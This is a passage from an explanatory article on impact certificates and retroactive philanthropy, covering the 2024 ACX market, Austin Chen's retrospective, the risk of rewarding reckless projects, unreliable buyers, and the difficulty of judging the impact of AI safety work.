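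The largest market opened in March 2024, for projects that had just missed out on an ordinary ACX grant. Five funders expressed interest in buying successful certificates a year later: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Alexander's next round of grants, and three parts of EA Funds (the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund). He expected each funder to pay what it would have granted at the start, divided by the chance of success it would have given the project. A funder willing to grant $20,000 for a conference with a 50% chance of going well would later pay $40,000 for a good one.

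Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, while ACX gave $1.35 million directly to 33 others. Investor interest was so low that Manifund recruited 24 people to invest $500 each from a single donor's money, and gave one of them another $5,000. American securities law also made it hard to let the general public invest for profit, so investors could take their winnings only as money to give to other charities.

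In one of the AI projects, *Run a public online Turing Test with a variety of models*, the doctoral student Cameron Jones (camrobjones) sought $5,000 to test whether people could tell chatbots from humans in a short conversation. He sold about half his shares for $1,999. He gave himself a 95% chance of running about 5,000 games within three months, and a 40% chance of finding a set-up in which a model reliably passed as human. In 2025 he and his supervisor reported that people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of conversations when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. A buyer would still have to decide how much of that result the $1,999 had paid for, and whether the result made anyone safer.

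The promised purchases were delayed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* (2025), Alexander called the plan to judge the certificates by the same standards as new applications "meaningless/underspecified", because only finished projects have a record. He considered asking experts to guess what the results were worth, or somehow disguising the old projects as new ones. That October, he wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2025* that he had not got to the certificates yet.

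### Chen's verdict

In 2026 Chen proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. Chen still thinks such markets are the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, but he has given up on proving it with small trials. At that size, he wrote, "the whole endeavor isn't really worth the complication", because people with the skills of a good early investor are scarce and organising everyone takes too much time.

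The 2023 figures support him. If each of the five judges had spent two hours on each of the 18 projects, they would have used 180 hours to divide $31,000. At $60 an hour, their time would have cost $10,800, more than a third of the money they were awarding, not counting the investors' time or the cost of building the website. A market distributing $31 million could afford much more careful judging. Chen also thinks AI models could make certificates cheaper to price.

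He mainly suggests that founders set up ordinary companies, including public benefit corporations (for-profit companies with a stated social purpose). A small funder such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund could buy shares in a new testing company. If the company did good work, a large funder such as Coefficient Giving could pay it a prize, sign a contract to buy its services, or invest at a higher valuation. The early funder could then sell its shares and spend the proceeds on something else. Lawyers and investors already know how to handle ownership, pay and disputes in companies, so nobody would need to invent new rules.

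Impact certificates would have helped the first four backers of Timaeus. As donors, they owned nothing they could sell when the group merged with Resolution and a much larger grant arrived from Coefficient.

But a company's shares rise in value with its expected profits, whether or not it makes AI safer. A company that tests models might earn more for its shareholders by helping developers improve those models. With a certificate, the later funder can refuse to pay for that part of the work. Alexander also worried that ACX Grants would need venture capital expertise and more legal work, and might hesitate to help a company's competitors once it owned shares. Companies are also a poor fit for research that nobody will buy, and Chen accepts that much of the best AI safety work takes place in nonprofits such as METR and MATS. Manifund plans to demonstrate certificates for these nonprofits with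 pretend money first.

### Harm that didn't happen

Any scheme that pays only for good results can encourage people to gamble with other people's safety. Suppose a $40,000 project has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 200 units of harm. On average it does 20 units of net harm, so a grantmaker who knew the odds would refuse it. An investor who gets $100,000 if the project goes well, and nothing if it goes badly, would get back $60,000 on average, a 50% profit. The investor can lose at most $40,000, however much damage the project does.

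A retroactive funder that sees only that a project went well will pay for the good result and ignore the harm the project risked. Prizes have the same flaw. A contest to demonstrate dangerous AI abilities could reward a team that took reckless risks and happened to avoid an accident.

The discussion of *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* offers a remedy called attributed impact, under which a later funder would never credit a project with more good than people expected of it at the start. The project above had a negative expected value, so it could earn nothing even if it succeeded, and investors would have no reason to back it.

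Applied strictly, this rule would also discourage useful long shots. The investor estimated that the sabotage detector had a 40% chance of being worth $200,000, for an expected value of $80,000. If the funder paid no more than that for a success, the investor's shares would bring in at most $64,000. With a 30% chance of a payout, the investor would receive at most $19,200 on average, less than half of what the shares had cost. A better rule would refuse to pay for projects whose expected effect was harmful, but pay the full value for the others.

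Astral Codex Ten (ACX) came closer to this second approach. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, Alexander noted that AI safety projects were especially dangerous in this respect. The organisers planned to screen out projects that risked severe harm, and to encourage the later funders not to reward any that could have caused harm. This protection depends on somebody assessing the dangers of every project in advance, which is much of the work that certificates were supposed to save. The screeners would also need to agree on which projects are dangerous, and AI safety specialists disagree even about whether something as basic as faster AI progress is dangerous.

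### Missing buyers and work that needed no payment

A promise to pay later can change what people do only if they believe it. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. FTX collapsed in November, ending the contest. Anyone who had already spent weeks on an entry had to look for another prize. The following year, Open Philanthropy ran a $225,000 contest they could enter, but its prizes were much smaller.

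Astral Codex Ten warned investors in the 2024 market about this kind of risk. It said that the funders might lose money, dislike the results or prefer new applicants, and that Alexander would not buy any certificate he valued at less than half its starting price. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the five possible buyers, has since announced that it is closing. A funder could remove much of this risk by putting the money in a separate account and signing a contract with clear conditions. But it would then have to specify what counts as success, which would make a certificate more like a prize.

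Even when buyers appear, they may pay for work that would have happened anyway. The creator of the Base Rate Times, a news site built around prediction markets, valued his project at $20,000 in the 2023 round. Nobody invested, so he built it with his own money, and Alexander's team judged the result worth $6,000. A retroactive payment would have rewarded good work without causing it.

Suppose people would finish 80 good projects without any promise of retroactive payment, and a trusted promise raises the number to 100. If the funder pays $10,000 for each project, it spends $1 million to get 20 extra projects, or $50,000 apiece. If people doubt that the funder will pay, and the promise produces only four extra projects, it spends $840,000 to get them, or $210,000 apiece. Paying only for projects that needed the money would be much cheaper, but the funder would have to know what each person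 would have done without it.

One reader of Chen's retrospective suggested limiting retroactive payments to a defined group, such as graduates of a particular fellowship, or giving more money to grantees who have done well. Chen thinks Coefficient already does something similar with its large grants to Resolution and Redwood Research. A successful group can use such a grant for new work, so the money may do some good even if it had no influence on the group's earlier work.

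### What a later funder can see

The strongest argument for paying afterwards is that the funder knows more by then. In the hypothetical five-step chain from a test for dangerous abilities to a prevented catastrophe, each step has a 60% chance of success, which makes the overall chance 8%. A funder that waits until a regulator has adopted the test knows that the first two steps succeeded, so the chance is now 22%. The certificate should then be worth nearly three times as much, but its price still depends on a guess about the last three steps.

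Judging projects later would resolve more of the uncertainty about their value. Investors want their money back, but paying them early favours projects that show results quickly. In the 2023 round, one project was building a certificate market for investigative journalism in India. Four judges gave it fairly low values, while the fifth valued it at $50,000 because of what it might become. Alexander offered its backers either the median, $1,000, or a later verdict that could pay them anything from nothing to $10,000.

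The judges in 2023 had to rely on proxies even for finished work. The Maryland teacher had expected about ten students and got 60. Alexander roughly estimated how many would go on to give money or take useful jobs, which put the value of the classes at about $100,000. He distrusted that figure, and most judges settled on $5,000 to $10,000. In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, Chen admitted that money raised and hours worked had influenced his valuations more than the projects' effects had. He could imagine somebody persuading him to double or halve any of them.

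Impact is even harder to judge in AI safety, because nobody can observe a disaster that was prevented. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* points out that getting a government to pass AI safety rules is only an intermediate result unless those rules prevent a disaster. Alexander was impressed by his lobbying grantees, but he had also met grantmakers who feared that a seemingly excellent lobbying group they had funded was doing net harm by taking attention away from better ones. These grantmakers knew what the group had achieved but not whether it had helped. Chen guesses that "the final retro buyer of impact will be God", or perhaps a future superintelligent AI that shares human values.

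One of the projects that lost money in 2023 was a study of this kind of judgement. The judges valued it at $2,000, a third less than its investors had paid. David Rhys Bernard, who had also tested the economists' surrogate index, collected 25,000 forecasts from 1,400 people about the results of seven randomised experiments. He found that forecasters strongly overestimated how closely short-term results were related to long-term ones.
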